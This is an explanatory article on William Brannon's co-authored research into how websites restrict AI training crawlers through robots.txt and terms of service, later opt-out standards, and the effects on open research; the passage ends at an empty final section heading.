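# William Brannon on training-data consent, fair use and open research

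## William Brannon and the 2024 audit of 14,000 websites

William Brannon studies language models and public opinion, and received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 2025. He has also co-authored several studies of the text that developers use to train AI systems. Much of that text comes from the public web, and the people who published it there wrote it for other purposes. Whether they have agreed to its use in AI training, and how they could refuse, became a pressing question in 2023, when site owners began to block the programs that collect training text.

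The central study, published in July 2024, covered about 14,000 websites. Brannon and his co-authors used it to argue that robots.txt, the text file most sites use to turn away web crawlers, is a poor way to express consent, and that the web needs better machine-readable signals. They warned that growing restrictions on crawling would hurt academic and non-profit research as well as the companies that provoked the restrictions. They also suggested, with many caveats, that their data bear on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

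### Brannon's part in the work

Training data was a sideline for Brannon, who worked at MIT's Center for Constructive Communication, a group based at the Media Lab. His dissertation under Deb Roy, *Language Models as Opinion Models* (2025), is about media and persuasion rather than consent or copyright. In it, he compared 518,000 hours of US talk radio with 26.6 million tweets, then tested how well language models can predict which messages will persuade which people.

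The papers on training data come from the Data Provenance Initiative, which Mozilla Foundation's *AI Training Can Undermine the Open Web* describes as a volunteer research collective of more than 50 contributors. The contributors come from inside and outside universities, and a Mozilla fund supports their work. The project page, MIT Media Lab's *Data Provenance for AI*, lists Brannon among its former graduate students. He was the fourth author of an April 2024 position paper, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues' *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024), and of the policy brief that followed in June, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues' *How to Fix Data Authenticity, Data Consent & Data Provenance for AI* (2024).

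Brannon appears to have made no public statement of his own on these issues, whether in a solo essay, an interview or a quoted remark. The closest is a January 2024 talk in the speaker series of Mozilla Foundation's *Data Futures Lab*, where he, Shayne Longpre and Naana Obeng-Marnu presented a map of more than 2,000 fine-tuning datasets (the smaller, curated sets that developers use to shape a model after its general training). Longpre and Robert Mahari were the guests when Stack Overflow's podcast discussed the 2024 audit that October, in *Tragedy of the data commons* (2024). The arguments therefore come from groups of authors, and it is unclear from the record how far Brannon personally holds each one.

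Brannon's part in the audit is better documented. *Consent in Crisis*, the paper by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues that reports the audit, lists who did what in its version for the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Brannon is the sixth of 49 authors. He and Longpre led two analyses together, the comparison of robots.txt files with terms of service and the study of what kinds of website the training text comes from. He was also one of four leads on the visualisations, and he helped to design and check the human annotation. He is not listed under writing, legal analysis, historical trends or the forecast. Ariel Lee, another co-author, was a lead on the last two. The figures on change over time are therefore mainly other people's work, but he was much more closely involved in the comparison of large and ordinary websites.

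### Crawlers, robots.txt and the three corpora

A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies what it finds. Search engines and archives have long depended on crawlers, and AI developers now do too. Each crawler has a name, called its user agent. OpenAI's training crawler is GPTBot, and Google's search crawler is Googlebot. A site owner can ask crawlers to stay out by putting a robots.txt file on the site. The file lists user agents by name, or uses an asterisk to mean all of them, and says which parts of the site they should not fetch. The convention dates from 1994 and became a formal internet specification in 2022. Compliance is voluntary, though all the major search engines comply.

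Most sites also have terms of service, which can make distinctions that robots.txt cannot. A court may treat these terms as a contract, but most crawlers ignore them. A site's terms and its robots.txt often contradict each other.

Common Crawl is a non-profit archive that has collected hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008 and publishes a new batch each month. Few AI developers use the raw archive. They or others first remove duplicates, low-quality pages and personal information to make a corpus. The audit examined three corpora that anyone can download. C4 draws on pages that Common Crawl gathered in April 2019 from 15.9 million web domains. RefinedWeb covers 2008 to February 2023 and 33.2 million domains, and Dolma covers May 2020 to June 2023 and 45.2 million domains. About 10.1 million domains appear in all three.

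### How the audit worked

Earlier audits had examined the datasets themselves, but Longpre and colleagues examined what the owners of the source websites now permitted. For the head sample, they took the 2,000 domains that contribute the most text to each of the three corpora, measured in tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), and merged the lists into about 3,950 domains. For the random sample, they picked 10,000 domains from the 10.1 million that all three corpora share. Because a site had to pass three sets of filters to appear in all three, even the random sample probably leans towards better-known and better-maintained sites, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge.

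Paid annotators visited every site in the head sample and 2,000 of the random ones. They recorded each site's purpose, whether it carried advertisements or a paywall, what media it contained and where its terms of service were. The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the terms by their stance on crawling, AI and commercial use, and checked the results by hand on 100 sites for each of three questions. The model's precision and recall were between 0.85 and 0.92, which is good enough for a broad picture, but it may have misread a fair number of the documents.

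To track changes over time, the team used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages. They retrieved each site's robots.txt file and terms at monthly intervals from January 2016 to April 2024, leaving out sites they could not retrieve. The archive saves popular sites often and obscure ones rarely, so some changes to obscure sites will have been recorded late or not at all.

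### What the audit found in April 2024

As late as mid-2023, sites with restrictive robots.txt files accounted for only about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora. By April 2024 the share was 5 to 7%. In the head sample it rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33%, depending on the corpus. The increase came straight after OpenAI introduced GPTBot and Google introduced Google-Extended, a user agent that lets site owners refuse AI training without leaving Google's search results. Restrictions grew most among news sites, from 3% of their tokens in the head sample in 2023 to nearly 45% a year later.

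Terms of service had been tightening for longer and covered much more text. By April 2024, about 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms restricted crawling. Clauses that name generative AI became common only in 2024.

The gap between 5% and 33% comes from the difference between large sites and the rest, which is the part of the analysis that Brannon and Longpre led. These are shares of sites, not of tokens:

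| | Top 100 sites | Top 2,000 sites | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive robots.txt | 38.4% | 26.5% | 3.4% |
| Restrictive terms of service | 64.1% | 51.2% | 15.7% |
| Paywall | 31.8% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Advertisements | 54.6% | 53.2% | 5.4% |
| News or periodical | 45.6% | 50.0% | 5.3% |

A site in the top 2,000 was almost eight times as likely to have a restrictive robots.txt file as one picked at random, and far more likely to rely on advertising or subscriptions. Few of the company pages, personal sites and blogs in the long tail had added restrictions. Because these sites hold most of the text, the restricted share of a whole corpus stays low.

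That figure is an estimate, and an imprecise one for terms of service. Brannon and his coauthors observed the head of each corpus directly but extrapolated the rest from the random sample, where a few unusually large sites can swing the result. The 95% intervals for robots.txt are tolerable, at 5.0 ± 1.5% of tokens for C4, 6.6 ± 2.3% for RefinedWeb and 5.6 ± 1.9% for Dolma. For restrictive terms they are much wider, at 43.2 ± 15.2% for C4, 52.3 ± 15.4% for Dolma and 52.8 ± 30.3% for RefinedWeb, so the true share for RefinedWeb could be less than a quarter or more than four fifths. The abstract gives the C4 number as "a full 45%", with no range.

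### What counts as restricted

The audit counted all of a site's tokens as "restricted" if the site's robots.txt file fully banned the crawlers of at least one of seven organisations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The team rated each site's restrictions on a scale from no robots.txt file, through bans on particular folders, to a ban on the entire site.

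Under this rule, the text of a newspaper that blocks only GPTBot counts in full, just like the text of a site that bans every crawler. The total therefore overstates how much of the web had closed to all developers, and by a good margin, since in the head of C4 OpenAI was fully banned from 25.9% of tokens and no other organisation from more than 13.3%. The abstract's phrase "fully restricted from use" is stronger than the definition supports. The total also errs in the other direction, because it excludes sites that close only some of their pages.

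The remaining 93 to 95% is not text whose owners have agreed to its use, either. Longpre and colleagues explicitly decline to treat a missing or unrestrictive robots.txt file as consent.

### The forecast and the measurements since

The audit ended with a forecast made using SARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series forward from its past trend and seasonal pattern. Brannon and his co-authors expected robots.txt to restrict a further 2 to 4% of all tokens, and a further 7 to 11% of tokens in the head sample, by April 2025. They expected terms-of-service restrictions to rise by 6 to 10 percentage points across the full corpora. The forecast assumed that nothing from outside would disturb the trend, which they called "a very strong assumption", and they named lawsuits and changes in company practice as possible disruptions. The forecast also calls for caution because almost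 all the change in the robots.txt series happened in its last nine months or so, which leaves little data to estimate the new trend from.

For the corpora as a whole, the prediction has held up reasonably well. Adding the predicted increase to the 2024 level gives 7 to 11% by April 2025. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took FineWeb-Edu, a newer corpus of educational web pages, and removed every document from sites that, as of January 2025, blocked any crawler on a list of AI bots. The corpus shrank by 8%. They then removed all text from 1,158 news publishers, whether or not the publisher had objected, and lost about another 4%, which gives a rough idea of how much more text would be lost if every news publisher blocked AI crawlers.

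*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from Switzerland, describes a similar exercise at larger scale. The developers fetched the January 2025 robots.txt files of up to a million English-language domains and a million others, and applied them retroactively to pages collected since 2013. This removed roughly 8% of their English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. They kept the data when they couldn't find a robots.txt file, so the true share of restricted tokens may be a little higher.

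These two results are not fully independent, because both come from the Swiss AI Initiative and rely on robots.txt files from the same month. Their corpora and list of bots also differ from those in the audit. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt when it visits, so a corpus built later contains less text from sites that blocked it early, which lowers the measured loss. An 8% loss three months before the target date is consistent with the forecast but does not prove it, and the forecasts for the head sample and for terms of service remain untested.

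Counts of websites give some idea of what happened among the top sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) tracked news sites with a good reputation for accuracy and, using a rule close to the audit's, counted those that fully banned at least one AI crawler. The share rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), a study of publishers' traffic, found that about 75% of the publishers in its sample had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, compared with fewer than 10% of the top retailers. So news sites kept closing to AI crawlers after April 2024, and the difference between news and commerce that the audit had found persisted.

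Outside the news, the change was slower but widespread. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that in August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular websites fully blocked GPTBot and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's CCBot. Among the top thousand, 25.2% blocked GPTBot. Set beside the audit's 3.4% and 26.5%, these figures are only weak evidence that blocking had risen somewhat in the tail and held steady at the head. The 2025 paper ranks sites by visitors, while the audit ranks them by how much text they supply. The audit also counts sites that block any of seven organisations, and that count can never be lower than a count for GPTBot alone.

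The audit's figures cover April 2023 to April 2024, but they are still cited as if current. As late as September 2026, *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for letting sites state terms and prices to AI agents, used them as evidence of how far robots.txt restrictions had spread. The way sites block crawlers has also changed since the audit. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of global internet traffic according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), began to block AI crawlers by default. This kind of block works at the network level regardless of a site's robots.txt file, so a study that reads only those files can miss it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* also reports that between July 2025 and January 2026 nearly seven times as many sites actively blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers. By comparison, in the robots.txt files of the top million sites in late summer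 2025, the ratio of GPTBot bans to Googlebot bans was under three to one.

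## The case against robots.txt as a consent mechanism, and the signals proposed since

In an April 2024 position paper, published three months before the audit, Longpre, Brannon and six co-authors criticized robots.txt on two grounds. It has no enforcement mechanism, and it offers only a yes or a no, so a site owner cannot attach conditions to a yes. For example, they wrote that it cannot express the condition "only non-commercial open-source models may train on my data".

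They also had doubts about the alternatives available in 2024. Other groups had proposed files called learners.txt and ai.txt and a "noai" tag for artists' pages, but few sites or developers had adopted them. Every AI company would have to write its own code to honour each scheme, and many might not do so. The organisation Spawning AI was building a registry of consent decisions collected directly from creators, not from the sites hosting their work. This comes closer to asking the person whose consent is at issue, but someone has to collect the decisions work by work.

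The position paper therefore called for a unified provenance standard, a much larger project than improving robots.txt. Under the standard, a structured record would stay with each piece of data, whatever its type, through every repackaging and show its source, its licence and the uses its creator had agreed to. Longpre and colleagues did not draft the standard, and they warned that an onerous one could impose costs on poorly funded researchers and so help the largest developers.

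### Inconsistent signals in the 2024 audit

The position paper had no figures on how site owners used robots.txt, but the audit supplied them that July. Longpre and colleagues found that, of the sites that blocked at least one of the organisations studied, 91.5% blocked OpenAI, 83.4% blocked Anthropic and 72.0% blocked Google's AI training agent, but 52.3% blocked Cohere and 52.2% blocked Meta. They thought site owners probably did not know about the less familiar crawlers or could not keep their lists up to date.

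About 4.5% of sites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", which Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but did not block ClaudeBot, the crawler that Anthropic documents. The owners of these sites had apparently tried and failed to block Anthropic. The 4.5% presumably refers to the large sites, since only 3.4% of the random sample fully blocked any crawler.

The audit also measured contradictions between robots.txt files and terms of service. According to the paper, many sites had terms against crawling but no robots.txt file (35.1%), or a restrictive robots.txt file but no terms (20.3%). But these percentages come from a cross-tabulation that counts tokens in the head of C4, not websites. They cannot be shares of all those tokens, because by 2024 almost all the large sites had both a robots.txt file and terms. Most likely, 35.1% describes only the few sites without a robots.txt file and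 20.3% only the few without terms, which would make both kinds of mismatch rare.

The audit's figures for the top 2,000 sites give a sounder estimate. Restrictive terms were almost twice as common on these sites as restrictive robots.txt files. Even if every site with a restrictive file also had restrictive terms, about a quarter of the sites would have terms against crawling or AI but no full ban in robots.txt.

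### What the errors prove

Longpre and colleagues attribute these patterns to a protocol that was not designed for AI. That is plausible, but the patterns could have other causes, and the audit inferred site owners' intentions from their files rather than asking the owners.

The gap between OpenAI and Meta could be deliberate, since OpenAI was the best-known AI company and a publisher might well have wanted to refuse it in particular. The audit found even larger gaps for the Internet Archive, which sites blocked in 32.3% of cases, and for Google's search crawler, at 17.1%. Longpre and colleagues take those gaps as a sign that site owners may welcome archiving and search. They therefore treat the omission of a search engine's crawler as a choice but the omission of Meta's as an oversight, and a robots.txt file alone cannot show which interpretation is right.

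A mismatch between robots.txt and the terms of service isn't necessarily a mistake either. A newspaper may forbid scraping in its terms to preserve its legal options, but still allow crawlers in robots.txt because it needs traffic from Google. Lawyers often write the terms while engineers write the robots.txt file, and they may never have compared the two.

The false Anthropic names are harder to explain away, because nobody gains by blocking a crawler that does not exist while admitting the real one. The immediate cause may be carelessness, such as copying an old list, but these mistakes are bound to happen when millions of site owners must each track every AI company's crawler names. The evidence is good, though it concerns a small share of sites.

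The better argument against robots.txt is that it has no field for the purpose of a visit, so even a careful owner cannot specify which purposes are allowed. The audit found that sites whose terms allow only non-commercial use often had partly or fully restrictive robots.txt files, which may shut out academic crawlers that the terms would allow.

### Whether crawlers obey

A robots.txt file has no effect on a crawler that ignores it, and the audit did not measure compliance. Longpre and colleagues mention that publishers had accused several AI developers of bypassing robots.txt, but they could not confirm the accusations. They suspected that some companies treated collecting pages for training differently from fetching a page to answer a user's question. OpenAI had a separate user agent for each, GPTBot for training and ChatGPT-User for questions. Other companies may not have given their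 question-answering crawlers a name that sites could block, in which case they could honour a site's refusal of training and still fetch its pages to answer questions.

Common Crawl, by contrast, follows robots.txt and has removed material on request, including the *New York Times*'s in 2023, as Longpre and colleagues note in the position paper. These individual cases do not establish a compliance rate, so the audit's percentages describe what site owners asked for, not how much text developers actually went without.

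### Controlling use instead of access

In their audit, Longpre and colleagues proposed letting site owners control how others use their pages rather than who may fetch them. A site would choose from a standard set of purposes instead of listing company names. It could, for example, allow only search engines, only non-commercial AI, or only AI that credits its sources. They also suggested time limits, so that a newspaper could withhold new reporting for a while. The aim was to bring machine-readable rules close to what sites already write in their terms of service.

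A use-based signal in robots.txt would remove the need to know every crawler's name, but it would not settle whose consent the signal represents. Longpre and colleagues concede that site administrators are "often imperfect proxies for the actual copyright holders". The operator of a forum writes its robots.txt file, but its users wrote the posts, and they may disagree with the operator and with each other. The audit left it to readers, developers and legislators to decide which signals developers should be made to follow.

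### The 2024 workshop on AI opt-outs

In September 2024 the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the long-term design of the internet, held a two-day workshop in Washington on ways to opt out of AI. Longpre attended for the Data Provenance Initiative, and the organisers' report cites a presentation of the audit. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) was published in May 2026 as RFC 9969. The RFC series also contains the internet's formal standards, but this report is informational. It records what participants said, mostly without naming them, and is not presented as a consensus.

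Participants disagreed about whether opting out was a good thing. One AI vendor was untroubled by the audit's findings, saying that "there are plenty of tokens available". But the participants quickly agreed that the existing arrangements served neither side, and one said that "robots.txt is broken and we broke it". Publishers had to look up each vendor's rules and then keep watching for new vendors and changed policies, the same burden the audit had inferred from site owners' mistakes.

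Workshop participants also raised an objection to conditional consent. A crawler reads a site's preferences when it collects a page, but many of the uses owners care about happen much later, when someone runs the finished model. A general-purpose model cannot ignore particular pages for particular tasks, so it cannot apply a condition such as "non-commercial only". The developer can leave the text out or train a separate model for each combination of conditions, and participants found neither option appealing.

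That counts only partly against the position paper's example. A university can establish before training that it is a non-commercial developer and intends to release its model openly, but it cannot control what a company does with the model after that. A condition on who trains is therefore workable, but a condition on every later use is not, at least for a model that anyone can download.

Workshop participants also generally agreed that a complex vocabulary was unlikely to succeed, which is in tension with the audit's hope of approximating terms of service. Many thought that robots.txt could be only one part of a solution, since the site administrator controls it and it does not follow a page copied elsewhere. Labels embedded in a file travel with it, but software often strips them out, and plain text has no place for them. Registries avoid both problems but had not worked at anything close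 to web scale.

Participants' main complaint was that nobody could check whether AI companies were complying, but they broadly agreed to leave enforcement, auditing and crawler authentication out of the first round of standards work. That probably made agreement easier to reach, but it left the first of the position paper's two complaints unaddressed.

### The AI Preferences group

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took up the work and set up a working group called AI Preferences around the start of 2025. *Short Usage Strings for AI* (2025), an early proposal made as an individual submission to the IETF, compressed a site's wishes into a string such as "ai=n,search=y", meaning no to AI and yes to search. It covered how people use content, not how they acquire it, much as the audit had recommended.

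The group has since adopted two drafts. One defines the vocabulary, and the other, the IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), explains how to attach a preference to a page. A site can send it in an HTTP header, the technical information that accompanies a web page, or add a new kind of line to robots.txt. The blogger astral100 gives an example that admits every crawler but refuses training:

```
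User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

Agreeing on definitions has taken longer. Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute and helped organise the 2024 workshop, wrote in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that by November 2026 the group had nearly settled its definition of AI training. After heated argument, it had also provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search. It was still divided over uses that come after training, including grounding, in which a system gives a model web pages to draw on as it answers a question.

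*Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression*, a July 2026 draft by Vaughan of the Common Crawl Foundation, splits "machine readable" into five properties: whether software can find a preference, parse it, interpret it, act on it and verify it. Robots.txt does well on the first two. The audit's criticism is mainly about interpretation, and the workshop's is mainly about verification.

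### The shared opt-out of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a simpler signal that had not come through the group's adopted drafts. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted it to the IETF the same day. A site writes an ordinary robots.txt rule, but where the name of a crawler would normally go, it puts the name of a use. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

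```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This refuses AI training on the whole site except for the press kit. The abstract of Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* says the scheme adds "no new directive names and no new grammar". This matters in practice because Google's existing software discards robots.txt lines it does not recognise, as Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. It would therefore drop a Content-Usage line, whereas many crawlers already in service can read a rule with an unfamiliar name at the top.

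Site owners could easily miss that an asterisk does not cover the new name, and that a robots.txt file without the new rule leaves their preference about training unstated under the scheme. This applies to every file written before the announcement, however restrictive. The rule covers only what the operator does with pages after fetching them, and does not stop a crawler from fetching them.

None of the four companies was honouring the signal when they announced it, and their plans differ:

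| Company | Planned start | What else a site owner needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Grounding has a separate setting, page by page |
| Google | Early 2027 | Refusing training also refuses grounding in Gemini, unless the site has its own Google-Extended rule |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Existing rules for its crawlers still apply |
| Anthropic | No date; work has begun | No details of how it will apply the signal |

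The same line will therefore have different effects at different companies. At Google, a separate rule allowing Google-Extended would restore grounding but also permit training, because Google-Extended controls both. Microsoft is also retiring two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, that sites have used to refuse training and grounding. Sasson reports that once Microsoft detects either of its new preferences anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags across the whole site. An owner who adds the shared line but forgets to set the new grounding preference could lose a protection they meant to keep.

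In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls its participation a "voluntary effort". The document describing the signal is an individual draft, which anyone may submit and which has no formal standing at the IETF. It expires on 3 May 2027 unless Kelley renews it. Cooper points out that the draft's status may hardly matter, because a signal that the largest search and AI companies all read could become the standard in practice whatever the working group decides. She also notes that the signal has no equivalent rule for search, even though Google and Microsoft, which chose to support it, handle almost all web searches.

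A month later, on 25 November, *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns* (Nottingham, 2026) raised the handling of competition law on the working group's mailing list. On 28 November, *One Signal, Three Decisions* (Phillips, 2026) still described the signal as an individual draft without an enforcement mechanism, and noted that publishers could not verify that companies were following it.

The signal would address some of the problems the audit identified. A shared name would prevent site owners from blocking "claude-web" instead of ClaudeBot, and the signal lets them specify a use, as the audit recommended. But it covers only one use, and only four companies announced support. Meta and Cohere, the two AI developers that site owners most often left off their lists in 2024, were not among them.

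### A worked example

Suppose that a local history society runs a website. It would like search engines to list its pages, archives to preserve them and universities to train models on them, but it does not want companies to train commercial models on them. With the older method, its robots.txt file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
User-agent: Meta-ExternalAgent
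Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

The asterisk lets in search engines, archives and universities, but also any AI company that the society has not heard of. To refuse training by Microsoft, the society would also have to add a NoArchive or NoCache tag to its pages. If it admits Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, a company can download the archive and train on the society's pages without visiting the site. Blocking CCBot would keep those pages out of an archive that the society wanted to be in, and away from the university researchers who rely on it.

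With the new signal, the file is shorter:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

This handles archiving better. The society can let CCBot copy everything while stating that it does not want anyone to train on the result. A developer using the archive would have to look up that preference and respect it, as the developers of Apertus did with ordinary robots.txt files. The society would also need to keep its old list of crawlers until the four companies honour the signal.

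But the new rule also excludes the universities, because "AI training" is a single category that the society can only refuse or allow. The society could allow training in general and block commercial crawlers by name, but it would again need the list, with its gaps. The general rule would also conflict with the one for GPTBot, and OpenAI had not said at the time of the announcement which it would follow.

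The working group's own draft comes a little closer. Each Content-Usage line applies to a group of named crawlers, so the society could refuse training to everyone except a particular university's crawler. But it would have to know the crawler's name, and a research team that trains on Common Crawl's copy doesn't use a crawler of its own.

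## Whether closing the web hurts open research more than large companies

The history society could not refuse companies without also turning away some of the researchers it wanted to help. Longpre and colleagues warn that closing the web will hurt research as well as companies, which requires only that both use the same pages. The stronger claim, that open research loses more than large companies do, also requires that these companies can buy licences, hold copies from before the sites closed, and can run their own crawlers when a shared archive fails.

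In the audit, Longpre and colleagues call academic and non-commercial interests "secondary victims" of a conflict between creators and, mostly, commercial developers, but they don't claim that closing the web hurts open research more than large companies. Some of them went further in two interviews that Brannon took no part in. Longpre, Mahari, Ariel Lee and Campbell Lund told the Mozilla Foundation that if restrictions keep spreading and developers respect them, the best models will come only from incumbents, which have the money to license and curate data. On Stack Overflow's podcast, Longpre said of researchers that "their ability to access data is the first one that's going to go".

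### How a ban on companies reaches researchers

A publisher that wants to keep its articles out of commercial models can list the companies' crawlers in robots.txt. Because the list is tedious to keep current, some publishers use an asterisk to ban every crawler, including those run by universities. Others also block Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, because a company could get the same articles there. The worry about Common Crawl was reasonable, since it supplied about 60% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3, as Longpre and colleagues note in their position paper. But blocking Common Crawl also keeps the site's new pages from everyone else who relies on the archive. More than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, many of them on subjects unrelated to AI.

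The audit measured how much text sites had closed to each organisation by April 2024. These are shares of the tokens in the head of C4, counting only sites with a full ban:

| Organisation | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google (AI training) | 9.8% |
| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
| Google (search) | 1.0% |

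Sites had closed as much text to the non-profit Common Crawl as to Anthropic, but almost twice as much to OpenAI. A researcher using Common Crawl could therefore still get pages that OpenAI could not, if OpenAI obeyed robots.txt and had no licence for them. Longpre and colleagues observe that the differences tend to favour less widely known developers.

The table also suggests that blanket bans were rare among these large sites. An asterisk rule in robots.txt applies to every crawler the file does not name, so most blanket bans would also have blocked the Internet Archive, yet sites had closed only 3.2% of the text to it. A new university crawler would therefore have met few robots.txt bans. Researchers lost more through restrictions on Common Crawl, which matters most to those who cannot afford to crawl the web themselves.

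Robots.txt is only one barrier to crawling. Longpre described a "crawler's arms race" in which sites also use technical measures to tell bots from people, and these can stop a researcher's crawler as easily as a company's. Mahari said people in the crawling business had told him that access was getting much harder, even apart from robots.txt. Neither he nor Longpre had measured how much these other barriers restrict access.

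### Training with and without the closed sites

Fan and colleagues tested what a developer loses by honouring opt-outs. They trained two models of the same design from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 100 billion tokens of training data. One was trained on all of FineWeb-Edu, and the other on a version made 8% smaller by removing sites that blocked AI crawlers. Over ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the smaller version averaged 42.8 and the other 42.5.

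The compliant model's small lead comes entirely from one test, Winogrande, on which it scored 57.5 against 52.2, so the lead does not mean that honouring opt-outs improves a model. Over the other nine tests, the compliant model was about 0.3 points behind, which is probably noise. Removing the 1,158 news publishers as well made almost no difference.

The effect was so small partly because blogs and other sites had republished many of the articles, and those copies stayed in the corpus after the opt-outs. The share of documents with a long passage matching a *New York Times* page fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%.

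Medicine was the main exception. Fan and colleagues trained a compliant model, which had already seen 1.6 trillion tokens, on another 100 billion, with or without medical sites that had opted out, such as WebMD and JAMA Network. Including those sites raised the score from 61.4 to 63.0 on questions drawn from biomedical papers, and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a set of health and science claims. In a shorter run, one score rose slightly and the other fell. Restoring the news sites had no clear effect, but they supplied only about 1 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion from the medical sites, so the experiment does not show that medical text is more useful per token than news text.

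If these results hold for larger models, licensing all the blocked sites would add little to the general ability of a company's models, which counts against the prediction that only incumbents will train the best models. They may well not hold, because larger models memorise more, as Fan and colleagues point out, and may make better use of rare text. A licence may also cover material that crawlers never reached, such as articles behind a paywall.

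*Apertus* honours opt-outs on a much larger scale, with models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. It reports results close to the best for fully open models on multilingual tests, and better than those of some models from companies that keep their data private. But the project did not train a second 70-billion-parameter model on the unfiltered text, so we don't know how much the filter affects performance at that size. The project also had up to 4,096 specialised processors, which very few research groups can match.

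Both projects worked mostly with pages that Common Crawl had gathered before the sites blocked crawlers, so they cannot show what a researcher will lose as more of the web's new writing stays out of the archive.

### Openly licensed text

A developer can avoid most of the problem by using only text that is out of copyright or that its owners have licensed for any purpose. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), which Longpre co-wrote, describes an eight-terabyte corpus of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code.

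Kandpal and colleagues first trained a series of small, otherwise identical models on 28 billion tokens from different corpora. Their own corpus produced better results on every test than three earlier corpora built on similar principles. It also did better than FineWeb, a filtered collection of ordinary web pages, on academic and science questions, but clearly worse on several tests of common sense. They suspect that their corpus contains too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport.

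They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The first beat models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's original Llama, on more than half the tests, and the second was competitive with Llama 2, but reaching 2 trillion tokens meant repeating some sources up to 16 times. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which did better on most tests, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Some of that gap is due to computing power rather than access to text, but the supply of openly licensed text is also a constraint.

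Even this corpus depends on the archives that sites are blocking. Its general web pages come from 52 Common Crawl snapshots, and the Internet Archive supplied its Stack Exchange posts and digitised some of its old books.

### Open weights and open data

The success of open-weight models is weak evidence about whether closing the web hurts open research. Their developers publish the model but not its training text, and *Apertus* complains that they often disclose little about that text except the number of tokens. A company can license or scrape data in private and still release an open-weight model. If such models are only months behind the best closed ones, then several companies can get enough data, but a university may still be unable to assemble and publish a corpus.

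Researchers need the data itself for many experiments. Fan and colleagues could compare their two models only because they had the full text and could filter it. The *Apertus* developers inserted passages from old books in their training data, repeating them between 1 and 128 times, to measure how repetition affects what a model can reproduce from memory.

Publishing a corpus also exposes its makers to complaints that a company avoids by keeping its data secret. Kandpal and colleagues mention that the Pile, an earlier open corpus, drew takedown notices under US copyright law. In the position paper, Longpre and colleagues write that companies have an incentive to disclose less because disclosure makes legal action more likely. This supports the stronger claim better than the blocking rates do, although the disadvantage comes from copyright law, not robots.txt.

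### The Internet Archive in 2026

In January 2026 Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported that the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and other major publishers were limiting the Internet Archive's access because they feared AI scraping. By May, Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, had found the same at hundreds of smaller titles. Chains such as McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing made some of these decisions, so there were far fewer decisions than outlets. Fortune (2026) cites a count by *Wired* of 241 sites that deny access to the Archive's crawler. Neither count is comparable with the audit's 3.2%, which is a share of text.

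Robert Hahn of the *Guardian*, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*, explained the reasoning. He said the Archive's programming interface "would have been an obvious place" for AI companies to connect their machines. He thought the Wayback Machine was less risky because its data is less well structured. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, told reporters that it has controls to prevent large-scale extraction.

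The blocks on the Internet Archive give the stronger claim its best support. A company that wants a newspaper's articles can try to buy them from the publisher, but a historian who wants to know what an article said before it was edited needs an independent copy, which the publisher cannot sell. Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026) compares the blocks to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep its back issues.

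Research on consent suffers too. Brannon and his co-authors relied entirely on the Wayback Machine for their history of robots.txt files and terms of service. When Fan and colleagues made a similar timeline for the 20 sites that lost the most documents to their filter, they had to leave out the *Guardian* because they could not reach it through the Archive's interface. The shared opt-out of October 2026 might ease this conflict, but only if publishers trust AI companies to respect it.

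### What large companies can buy

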